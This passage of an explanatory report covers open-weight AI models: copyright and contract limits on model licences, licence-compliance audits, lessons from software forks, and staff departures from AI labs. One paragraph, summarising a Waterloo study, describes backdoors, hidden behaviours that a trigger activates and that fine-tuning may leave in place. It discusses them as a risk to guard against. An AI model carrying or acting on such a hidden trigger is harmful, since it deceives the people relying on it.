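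This is a strong case against copyright in ordinary pre-trained weights. It is less certain for a model whose developer wrote many of the training examples, because the developer would own those examples and the model might reproduce some of them. Copyright can also cover the code and documentation that developers publish with their weights, but that gives them little control over someone who runs the weights with other software.

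Later writers mostly accept the point about copyright and argue about what should follow. Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent by 2026 but think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) agrees that weights fall outside copyright and observes that companies now use contracts to get the exclusive control that copyright doesn't give them. McCabe recommends that courts examine such contracts more closely before enforcing them, without treating contracts in general as suspect.

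### Whom a contract binds

If copyright fails, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract, which requires the user's agreement. Meta's licence treats either a click on "I Accept" or any use of the materials as acceptance. A click is good evidence of agreement, but use alone is weaker. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to when the user had no real notice of them.

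The contract must also survive a doctrine called preemption. In the United States, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. This can happen even when copyright doesn't protect the material, because Congress may have meant to leave it free for everyone. The courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a contract that barred commercial use of a database, because it considered a contractual promise different from copyright.
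- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected an attempt by Genius, a song-lyrics site, to use its terms of service against copying. Genius didn't own the lyrics.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected X's claims against a company that collected public posts. He thought X was trying to create a private copyright system for material it didn't own.

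None of these cases involved model weights, and the outcome for a licence could depend on where the developer sues and which clause it tries to enforce. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the least likely to survive, since they directly restrict copying and reuse and also hinder competition. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance because it protects privacy and not just the developer's control over copying. Bans on commercial use fall somewhere in between.

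A licence may give a developer the least help in controlling a model's capability. The older Gemma terms define derivative models to include those trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly. Google could try to use that definition against distillation, but its claim would be close to the kind that the New York court rejected.

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a company accepts the Llama 4 licence, downloads the model and posts a copy without the licence. A student then downloads that copy without seeing Meta's terms. Meta could sue the company for breach of contract, but not the student, who never agreed to the licence. If Meta had a copyright in the weights, it could sue both, because copyright applies even to people who have no contract with the owner.

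Developers try to close this gap by requiring each distributor to impose the terms on the next recipient. The Gemma terms also define Gemma to include copies from any source. However, if one distributor drops the terms, later recipients may never agree to them, and a definition in a contract can't bind someone who never agreed to the contract. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later recipients of software, but Henderson and Lemley expect them to be reluctant when the developer has no property right to attach the restrictions to.

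### What a court could order

A copyright owner can ask a US court to stop infringement and, if it registered the work in time, can claim damages without proving a loss. In an ordinary contract case, the court tries to compensate the developer for its losses from the breach. A developer that gave its model away would struggle to quantify its loss when somebody used the model to write propaganda.

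Moonshot is in a better position with Kimi K3. The licence's clause on large hosts concerns a commercial agreement, so Moonshot could point to the fee a host avoided by not signing one. Henderson and Lemley note that promises to pay often survive preemption. Moonshot would still need a court to find that the host had accepted the licence.

If Meta ended someone's Llama licence, it could ask a court to order that person to delete the model, but the order would not affect other people's copies. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), misusing a lawfully obtained file is not computer hacking. Trade secret law doesn't protect published weights either, because they are no longer secret.

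As enacted in 2024, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative AI systems to make licensees preserve a feature that marks the output as AI-made. Henderson and Lemley explain that if a developer learns that a licensee has removed the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The state can enforce that duty itself, but a developer can revoke only a licence that allows revocation, and it has to know who the licensee is.

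When their article appeared in 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its model terms. Developers had suspended accounts and sent threats. The first public dispute over a major open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, ended without a ruling. There had been suitable cases. Many people have made sexual images of others without their consent using open image models whose licences forbid it, but the San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, sued the operators of websites offering such images.

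Cost is part of the explanation, though the largest developers can afford lawyers. They may also worry about the precedent a win would set. AI companies train their models on material from websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, and defend the practice in court. If a developer persuaded a judge to enforce similar terms against its own users, the people suing it could use that ruling against it.

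Henderson and Lemley think the weakness of these terms is mostly a good thing. They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, because companies write licences to suit themselves and are more likely to enforce clauses that restrict competitors than clauses that protect the public. Chae and colleagues instead want licences designed for open weights, with the use policy built in. Better drafting would fix problems such as the separation of Qwen's use policy from its licence. Legislation seems more promising where the weights lack copyright protection or the user never agreed to the licence, because better drafting would not solve either problem.

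### How often people follow the terms

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have published three large audits of AI licences. In the first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 1.6 million models. They then searched GitHub for projects that used any of about 9,100 popular models, and excluded those whose code only mentioned a model without loading it. That left 6,999 models and about 136,000 projects. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model's licence and a project's, nearly always because the project had a permissive licence and the model had a stricter one.

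Licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, accounted for most of the conflicts. Only 0.4% of the links from models with these licences led to a project that kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% non-compliance rate depends heavily on one rule, which counts a project as non-compliant if it uses a model with an AI-specific licence but leaves out that licence's terms. When the researchers applied two older sets of rules, designed for ordinary software, the rate was only 1.1% or 3.2%. They reasonably object that those rules don't cover AI licences. But many projects contain no weights, only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. The project's own code can have an MIT licence while the model stays under Meta's, and it is debatable whether such a project distributes the model. The 35.5% therefore measures how often projects leave out the licence terms, which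 is not the same as how often a court would find a breach.

A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), tested whether people met even the light duties of permissive licences. It traced 124,278 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. The researchers included only models with declared training data and Python applications that at least one GitHub user had starred. They then looked more closely at the chains in which all three parts had an MIT, Apache or BSD (another permissive licence) label.

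Of the models in that group, 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence named on their label. Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out to Google, in *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, that a Gemma 4 page also had an Apache 2.0 label but no licence file. Even when a model came with complete licence documents, only 5.75% of applications preserved its copyright notice.

The team warns that missing paperwork could leave a user without valid permission, making copying an infringement. An Italian court has reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software under a BSD licence. For model weights, the warning holds only if copyright protects them. If Henderson and Lemley are right, copying the weights in the United States without a licence file does not infringe copyright.

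The third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), followed 232,270 chains and compared licence types at each step. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but AI-specific licences survived only 4.2% of the moves from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts its use. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a recognisable licence of their own, 314 dropped that type of licence.

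The 4.2% is higher than the 0.4% in the 2025 audit, probably because the researchers selected and counted the chains differently. In both audits, very few applications kept the terms. The same five researchers wrote all three audits and used similar methods, so the audits don't independently confirm one another. The July audit compared labels without reading the full licences, and both 2026 audits could include only models that declared their training data, which make up 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. All three favoured popular models and public code, so they provide little evidence about private use inside companies.

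None of these studies measured whether people obeyed the use restrictions. Whether an application includes the StarCoder licence doesn't show whether its use complies with those restrictions. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Some of these researchers also built a tool for writing use-restricted licences, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard such licences are to police. Software that scans code can detect a model in a project, but it can't detect how people use the model. Developers therefore depend largely on complaints from the public, and Meta's policy asks users to report violations.

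### Where licences have force

Licences work best on large companies. A large company is easy to find, unlike an anonymous user with a downloaded file. It also has a legal department, assets that a developer can pursue and often a business relationship with the developer that it wants to keep. Henderson and Lemley expect such a company to follow doubtful terms even if it would probably win in court, because the case would be slow and expensive.

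Cloud hosts pass a model licence's terms on to their customers, and the licence gives hosts a reason to police compliance. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the Llama licences and use policies and makes customers responsible for complying with them. For Kimi models, Databricks forbids customers from removing licence notices and can suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking the terms.

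Moonshot designed the Kimi K3 licence around these companies. Interconnected called the licence's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. They may have agreements with Moonshot or may simply have matched its price. If the clause is enforceable, Moonshot can influence who sells its model at scale while individuals and small firms use it freely.

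Meta's 700 million threshold has a similar purpose but affects far fewer companies. Only a handful of technology companies have that many monthly users, and they are the rivals Meta would most want to bring into negotiations. The clause that ends the licence of anyone who sues over Llama also matters most to companies, since they are more likely to own patents and to have products that rely on the model.

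A developer's control over a model's name is more secure than its control over the weights, because trademark law applies even to people who never accepted the licence and doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. If someone alters Llama and sells the result as Meta's official model, Meta can object. Trademark law helps a developer keep its own versions distinct from other people's, but it can't stop them from continuing to develop the model under another name.

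The terms also affect people who follow rules out of principle. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally circumventing the model's safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley point out that it makes no exception for good-faith research. This may deter a university team from testing how easily those safeguards can be removed, but it won't deter someone who intends to misuse the model and can remove them in private.

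## How projects continue without their original developer

Once a developer releases a project under a licence that permits copying and changes, other people can take over its development. Open-source programmers have been able to do this for decades. If they dislike what a project's owner is doing, or if the owner stops work, they can fork the project and continue without the owner's consent.

Programmers use the word "fork" in two ways. On GitHub, a fork is often just a personal copy in which someone prepares a change for the original project. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studies "hard" forks, which start a separate line of development that often competes with the original. Hard forks are the kind that limit an owner's control, but they are rare, partly because they divide a project's programmers and users and leave both sides fixing many of the same bugs. Foster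 cites an earlier count that found only 13 hard forks before 1998.

### What a fork needs

A group that wants to fork a program starts with the last version whose licence lets people change and share it. According to env0's *Announcing OpenTF fork of Terraform*, the companies that forked Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, planned to start from the last commit (a recorded change to the code) under the old licence.

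Next, the group has to remove whatever it has no right to use, including the name. Amazon had to do this when it forked Elasticsearch, a search engine owned by the company Elastic. *Introducing OpenSearch*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes "substantial work" to remove Elastic's branding and commercial features. The code Amazon published in April 2021 was incomplete and unsuitable for production use. AWS's *OpenSearch 1.0 launches* announced the first production-ready version that July.

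The fork then needs maintainers to review changes, fix security holes and publish new versions. Volunteers can do this for a small program, but a large one usually needs people whose employers pay for their time. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, said the companies behind OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had committed at least 18 full-time developers for five years. env0 said Terraform's owner, HashiCorp, had effectively maintained the original with about five developers, but env0 was promoting the fork and so had a reason to make HashiCorp's effort look small. Foster counted 21 HashiCorp employees who made at least five commits in the year before the fork, though some may have spent little time on Terraform.

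Finally, users have to switch to the fork, which is easiest if it works with what they already have. *Next Generation Cloud-native In-Memory Stores* (2025) compared several alternatives to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. Valkey, a 2024 fork, accepted all the same commands and configuration files, so a business could replace Redis with few changes to its code. KeyDB, an older fork, had the legal right to continue and was about 95% compatible, but the paper warned that its long-term maintenance was uncertain because so little development was going on.

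### Four software forks

| Original and fork | What the owner changed | Who forked it, and how soon | What the owner did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice, LibreOffice | Oracle bought the owner, Sun, in January 2010; the licence stayed the same | Existing contributors, after about eight months | Gave the code and name to the Apache Software Foundation in 2011 |
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | Elastic moved from Apache 2.0 to two restrictive licences in February 2021 | Amazon, after about ten weeks | Added an open-source licence in August 2024 |
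| Terraform, OpenTofu | HashiCorp moved from an open-source licence to a restrictive one in August 2023 | A group of companies that used Terraform, after 15 days | Had not reversed the change by May 2026 |
| Redis, Valkey | Redis moved from the permissive BSD licence to two restrictive ones in March 2024 | Existing contributors and their employers, after eight days | Added an open-source licence in May 2025 |

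OpenOffice, a free office suite, is the only one of the four whose owner gave up the project. After Oracle bought Sun, many contributors doubted that it would look after OpenOffice. In September 2010 they set up The Document Foundation, launched LibreOffice and invited Oracle to join them and donate the OpenOffice name. Oracle declined. It ended its commercial version in April 2011 and gave the code and the name to Apache two months later. Development continued in LibreOffice, which had by then replaced OpenOffice in several major Linux distributions.

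The other three owners wanted to keep developing their software but limit who could make money from it. Foster describes a common sequence in which a company builds its business on an open-source program, large cloud providers sell the same program as a service, and investors press the company for better returns. The company then adopts a licence that makes it harder for the cloud providers to compete.

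HashiCorp (2023) announced that all future releases of its products would use the Business Source License. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* lets anyone read and change the code, and use it in production except in a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's own. Each version becomes open source after a set period of up to four years (*Open Source at a Crossroads*, 2025), but a competitor that waited would be selling four-year-old software. More than 100 companies asked HashiCorp to change its mind, according to OpenTofu, and some of them started the fork when it didn't.

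In 2018, Elastic wrote that it would never change the licence of its open-source code, a promise that AWS quoted back to it in 2021. Redis, the company that owns the database, also said in 2018 that the core program would always stay under the BSD licence. Both companies later changed their licences, but the old licences still allowed anyone to continue from the old versions.

Foster measured who wrote the code before and after each licence change. In the year before, Elastic's staff contributed 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch and HashiCorp's staff contributed 93% of those added to Terraform, so neither company had much outside labour to lose. Redis had more, as 12 regular contributors from other organisations made 54% of the commits in the year before its change, although many of these commits were small and the group added only 12% of the new lines. In the six months afterwards,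 no outsider made five or more commits.

Many of those people went to Valkey. Of the 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 had worked on Redis. Madelyn Olson, one of Valkey's founders, had spent four years on Redis's core team while employed elsewhere. She said the fork let contributors "pick up where we left off" (Linux Foundation, 2024). The contributors' experience with Redis helps explain how Valkey could start eight days after Redis changed its licence.

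But a fork doesn't always need people from the original project. None of the regular contributors to OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had worked on Terraform itself. They could read the code, run its tests and learn how it worked, and several of their employers sold services that depended on it. Amazon had only slightly more experience when it forked Elasticsearch. A few of its employees had contributed to the original, and one of them had worked at Elastic.

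Elastic and Redis eventually added the AGPL, an open-source licence, as an option. This only partly restored their old terms, because the AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, had rejoined the company in late 2024 and hoped he had contributed a little to its decision.

Elastic and Redis both defend their original licence changes. Elastic says it expected a fork and that its plan worked, because Amazon now invests in a product with a different name and customers are less confused. Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), says in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the change achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintain their own fork, but admits that it hurt the company's relationship with the community. Both companies have an obvious interest in presenting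 the changes as successful. Foster cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found no evidence that such changes improved companies' financial results.

When the owners returned to open-source licences, they could not easily bring everyone back because the forks already had their own staff and users. Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation 18 days after Elastic's announcement. When Redis added the AGPL, Valkey had more than 700 contributors, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. Linux distributions had also begun to offer Valkey in place of Redis, so Redis lost a valuable source of new users, according to Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025).

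### What the owner keeps, and what a foundation changes

The owner of a forked project keeps its name, usually as a trademark, and its commit rights, the authority to accept changes into the official version. Amazon could develop Elasticsearch's code as it liked, but it had to sell the result under another name, OpenSearch, and couldn't add its changes to Elastic's version without Elastic's approval.

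Copyright matters when an owner wants to change the licence for future versions. People normally own the copyright in the code they write, even for someone else's project, so many companies ask outside contributors to sign a contributor agreement that gives the company broad rights over their work or transfers the copyright to it. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) catalogues licence changes and other setbacks in 105 open-source data and AI projects, and attributes every licence change to these agreements.

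That probably overstates the importance of contributor agreements. Under a permissive licence such as BSD, a company can combine outsiders' old code with new code under stricter terms, as long as it preserves the original notices. Redis could do this without a contributor agreement. Agreements matter more under a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. To change those terms, an owner without an agreement would have to get permission from every contributor or rewrite their code.

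Donating a project to a foundation can end a company's control over its name. The start-up Synadia donated its messaging software, NATS, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. In April 2025 Synadia tried to withdraw NATS and put it under the Business Source License, but it could not take the name because the Linux Foundation now owned the trademark. Under a settlement reached on May 1, NATS stayed open source and Synadia kept the right to sell a separate product under stricter terms.

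The same foundation could do less about Linkerd, a program that manages traffic between online services. Linkerd's core maintainers all worked for one start-up, Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant announced that it would stop publishing stable, ready-to-use versions through the open-source project and offer them only in its commercial product. The code remained open, and the foundation still had the name. But Buoyant employed the people who prepared the releases, so it could decide what they worked on.

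Dmitrenko found that 23 of 50 projects controlled by a single venture-funded company suffered at least one such setback between 2018 and May 2026, for example a restrictive licence or the removal of features. One of 40 foundation projects without venture funding did, and none of the 43 foundation projects abandoned its open-source licence. The sample was not random, and part of it came from a foundation's own membership list. A company that expects to restrict its software later may also avoid giving it to a foundation. The gap therefore probably overstates how much joining a foundation protects a project, though the NATS dispute shows that joining one can help.

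### When the key maintainers leave

Open-source projects usually lose their leaders because someone changes jobs, loses interest or runs out of time, rather than because of a dispute over a licence. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects in six groups of programming languages to find out how often leaders leave and how often someone else takes over.

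The study identified the key developers by using the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before a project was in serious trouble. Its algorithm estimates who knows each file best, based on who created it and who has changed it since. It then looks for the smallest group of people who are the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, this group was a single person.

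The researchers treated a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects, or 16%, had lost all their key developers at some point. Of these, 128, or 41%, recovered, meaning at least one new person did enough work to count as a key developer. A single new key developer was enough in 86% of the recoveries, and most of the new maintainers arrived within a year. Nearly half of the recoveries involved someone who had never contributed to the project before.

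Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the people who took over, and 33 replied. The most common motive, given by 17 of them, was that they were using the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, but five people said they had struggled to get access to the official repository, in some cases because the old maintainers were no longer around to grant it. They could have forked the project, but they would then have had to get users to find the fork.

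*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with bleaker results, applied the same algorithm to 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones. Of these projects, 89% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered.

Part of the difference may come from how the two teams counted. Avelino and colleagues measured a developer's absence against the project's latest commit, so a project in which everyone stopped on the same day would not count as abandoned. They also excluded projects labeled as unmaintained in their descriptions. Nourry and colleagues counted any developer who had made no commits for a year, which would also include people who had finished a small program.

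The studies also disagree about whether younger or older projects tend to recover, so age is a poor guide to whether a project will survive. In the 2019 study, the survivors were younger than the other abandoned projects. Avelino and colleagues suspect that some of the older projects were complete and needed little more work. The survivors were older in the 2024 study, and Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had more time to attract users who might step in.

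Both studies found that most abandoned projects did not recover, even though anyone could legally have continued them. When an owner stops work on open-source software, development may end unless somebody depends on the software enough to maintain it. Neither study measured how often companies maintain private copies for their own use, so some of these projects may have continued unseen.

### The descendants of open models

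People have also made many derivative models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can state which existing model they started from, and the researchers used these statements to draw family trees.

A model's family tree grows when people fine-tune the model, which means training it further, or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. They can also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights, or merge the model with others. One model from IBM's Granite series had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct children were quantised copies, and only two of the other five, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some families on the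 site span nearly 40 generations.

The licence changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child model pairs for which the researchers had licence data, usually to a less restrictive one. For example, many models derived from Gemma carry an Apache or MIT label, even though Google's older terms require people to pass on its restrictions. The licence audits likewise found that people who reused a model rarely kept its AI-specific terms.

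Later models also tend to have less documentation and list fewer languages, most often keeping English. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, is roughly twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase indicating that software generated the card. Models with the same parent resemble one another more than they resemble the parent, apparently because different people tend to make similar changes.

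Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions and labels but did not examine their weights. A model whose card lists only English may still produce French text. The trees also leave out any derivative whose uploader did not name its parent, and any that people keep only on their own machines.

Treating these trees as evidence that outsiders can continue a model's development has a more basic problem. A model trained from scratch starts a new tree, even if everyone regards it as the next version of an old one. The trees therefore show how people adapt a finished model but provide little evidence about who produces its successor. Thousands of people might compress a model or specialise it for their own work without anyone taking over the work of making it generally better.

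### Why weights are harder to continue than source code

An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and the full training recipe. This puts outsiders in a similar position to someone who has a program's object code but not the source code that programmers wrote. That person can run the program and perhaps alter parts of it, but will struggle to work out its design or rebuild it differently.

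A person can train a model to behave differently without understanding what any particular weight does, whereas changing object code usually requires working out which instructions to alter. Weights are easier to adapt in this respect, which is why an open model can have so many modified versions.

Rebuilding a frontier model is much harder than rebuilding ordinary software, even for someone who has all the ingredients. A programmer with the source code can usually compile a program in minutes or hours on an ordinary computer, then change a line and compile it again. An outside group rebuilding a frontier model would need to repeat all of pre-training, and it might have to pay for another run to test a different mix of data.

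Groups also find it difficult to combine their work. Open-source software, by contrast, can incorporate changes from hundreds of people because each change is a piece of text that a maintainer can read, test and accept separately. If two people edit different parts of a program, version-control software can usually combine their work automatically.

If two people download the same model and one trains it to write better legal summaries while the other trains it to solve chemistry problems, both may change many of the same weights. Nobody can read the weights and pick out the legal skill from one model and the chemistry skill from the other. Averaging the weights, which is one way to merge models, sometimes produces a model with both skills, but it can also weaken them. It generally works only if the two models have the same architecture and descend from the same model. Laufer and colleagues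 found that merged models were considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative.

Adapters offer a partial solution because each contributor's changes stay in a separate file, which a maintainer can test or discard. However, adapters can interfere with one another when used together. A community could also work together to collect data, improve the training code and write tests, but someone would then have to pay for a new training run that used everybody's work. Whoever paid would have a lot of influence over which contributions were included, much as a software maintainer does through commit rights.

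### When the releases stop

In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo in Canada warn that a developer of open models might stop releasing new versions, change the licence or concentrate on abilities that an organisation relying on those models doesn't need. The organisation could keep using and training its existing model, but unless it had the missing ingredients, it could not rebuild the model with different data, change the goal of pre-training or try another architecture. Lin and colleagues call this a "dead end", from which independent progress would take substantial effort.

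They see a second problem with relying on weights alone. An organisation that doesn't know how a model was trained can't easily tell whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Further training may fix every fault the organisation tests for but leave others in place. A software fork can inherit hidden faults too, but its maintainers can inspect the source code and remove the lines responsible.

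Lin and colleagues' answer is to build models whose entire training history is public. They describe training as a chain of steps from raw text to finished weights. A model is "fully open and sovereign" in their sense if the data and code for every step are available and no step depends on anything proprietary. Because the chain has to start somewhere, they accept widely used public datasets as a reasonable starting point.

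To show that this is feasible, they trained a family of small models called Gaggle from scratch. The models are rerankers, which score how relevant each document is to a search query so that a search system can put the best ones first. The team pre-trained them on a public collection of text, then fine-tuned them on public examples of relevant and irrelevant documents. Most of the experiments needed only a few chips, and the models were competitive with rerankers that other researchers had built on open-weight models.

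This is encouraging for specialised models but is much weaker evidence about general-purpose ones. Lin and colleagues think a group like theirs cannot realistically compete with the leading companies across a wide range of abilities. They also distinguish openness from control. If a developer publishes all its data and code, another organisation may know exactly how to rebuild the model but lack the money, chips or expertise to do it.

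A dead end for a model may be less serious for the organisations that use it. If Moonshot stopped publishing Kimi models, a business that used them could switch to another developer's open model. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, but not pre-train anything. This works only while other developers keep publishing good models, and Meta has already suggested that it may keep its most advanced ones private. For most users of open models, competition between developers probably offers better protection than the right to fork.

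### What it would take to fork a model

Suppose the laboratory that developed M, the hypothetical model with about 400 billion weights, released it under Apache 2.0 and then shut down. Suppose also that a group of hosting companies decided to continue M, much as OpenTofu's founders continued Terraform.

A fork of an open-weight model would begin much like a software fork. The group starting it already has permission to use and change the weights, and it can choose a new name if somebody else owns the old one. Users might switch even faster than they did with software, because the fork would initially be as good as the original, with hosts able to serve exactly the same weights through a compatible interface.

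A small team could then improve M's post-training, teach it to use new tools and repair some of its faults. A foundation could own the name, coordinate the work and stop any one host from taking over the official version. Foundations already do this for AI software. The Linux Foundation hosts PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for training models. The creator of OpenClaw, an agent program, planned to move it to a foundation. Both are made of code that people can edit in the usual way.

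The group would have much more trouble making M's successor. Eighteen full-time developers were a serious commitment for Terraform, but they could not pre-train a frontier model without an enormous budget for computing power. Besides M's name and weights, a foundation would need training data and either its own chips or members willing to pay for them. Some companies could afford this, but they would tend to be rival developers or large cloud providers, many of which already have their own models to improve.

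The group would also lack experienced people. Valkey's founders had learned how Redis worked by helping to build it in public, and OpenTofu's newcomers could study the source code. Outsiders who had used M for years would know a lot about its behaviour but little about the data its developer rejected or the training runs that failed. To learn about these, the group would need unusually complete records or some of the people who had trained M.

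## What departing staff take with them

When an engineer leaves a developer, the code, data, weights and experiment logs normally stay behind, but the engineer takes tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which ideas are worth testing and where to look first when a training run goes wrong.

### Two faults in one training run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Several things went wrong, and the team found two of the faults by different methods.

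The first problem appeared in the loss curve, which tracks how badly a model is predicting text. The curve was noisier than before, which reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled documents but not the shorter sequences of text inside each batch. They checked their new data-loading program and found that it read each document's sequences in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour. Someone who had never seen the earlier bug might have blamed the hardware or ignored the noise.

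The team found the second fault after the model had trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss was still falling and the logs looked normal, but SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same stage, despite having nearly twice as many weights. The team could make this comparison because they had saved copies of SmolLM2 throughout its training. They had already tested almost everything else that had changed, so they suspected the code that splits the model across several chips. It was using the same random seed for each chip's share of the weights, which made their starting values too similar. The team fixed the code and restarted the run within a day of noticing the gap.

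A replacement team could have found the second fault from the saved copies of SmolLM2, but would have had more trouble finding the first, because the main clue was someone's memory of an old bug.

Departing staff may know which plausible ideas have already failed, which can save a new employer the cost of testing them again. Research papers mostly report what worked, so outsiders rarely learn about the failures. For example, scientific papers look like ideal training data but can make a small model worse. Hugging Face has published accounts of two failures, so anyone can now avoid those particular mistakes.

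Hugging Face describes training as "a learning-by-doing discipline" in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains every year. It also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, though they would need more colleagues for post-training and for images or other media. If that is right, a few departures could remove much of a developer's experience with pre-training.

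### How a new employer uses what a recruit knows

A recruit can be useful almost immediately, for instance by advising against an experiment that is likely to fail. Once the recruit has built their knowledge into code and tests, or taught it to colleagues, the new employer can keep using it even if the recruit leaves.

Economists call gaining knowledge by recruiting another company's staff "learning by hiring". In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu studied the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. The engineers built on their former employers' ideas more often than did new colleagues who had never worked there.

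Singh and Agrawal, in *Recruiting for Ideas*, estimated that when a company hires an inventor, its use of that person's earlier inventions rises by about 202%. Almost half of the increase came from the inventors continuing to build on their own ideas, not from the company learning anything it would keep after they left.

The most sought-after AI researchers help their employers recruit. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists this ability alongside their judgement about which ideas to pursue and their experience of running enormous experiments. Recruiting matters because one person can rarely reproduce a frontier model alone, even if they remember perfectly how the last one was made.

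The new employer also needs data and computing power. An established rival already has both, but a start-up may not. Fortune (2026) suggested that a shortage of computing power might be one reason researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, a start-up led by a former OpenAI executive, to return to OpenAI. But many start-ups have no customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research.

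Some departing staff still rely on their former employer for computing power. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Google invested in it and supplies its computing power, according to FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*. Google can no longer direct their work, but it may still have some influence over them while they need its computing power.

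### Counting arrivals and departures

Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. It left out managers and executives, so its figures may miss some of the most prominent departures. The table gives the results for four developers, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

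| Developer | Period | Arrivals for each departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 | — |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | — |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

DeepMind's latest ratio covers a different period from the others, a quarter that wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data. The ratios also depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two laboratories each start the year with 100 people and lose ten of them. If one doubles in size, it must hire 110 people, or 11 for each departure. If the other grows by 20%, it must hire 30, or three for each departure. Both lose the same share of their original staff, but the first looks far better at keeping them. DeepMind's decline from 12 to two could therefore reflect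 slower hiring, more departures or both.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* cites a ratio of nearly 11 to 1, but this seems to compare only engineers moving between DeepMind and Anthropic in each direction.

Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and multimodal systems, because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Those percentages don't establish a net loss without the total numbers of leavers and joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left, so their number rose even though their share of the workforce may have fallen. The figures also don't show whether the newcomers were as experienced as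 the people they replaced.

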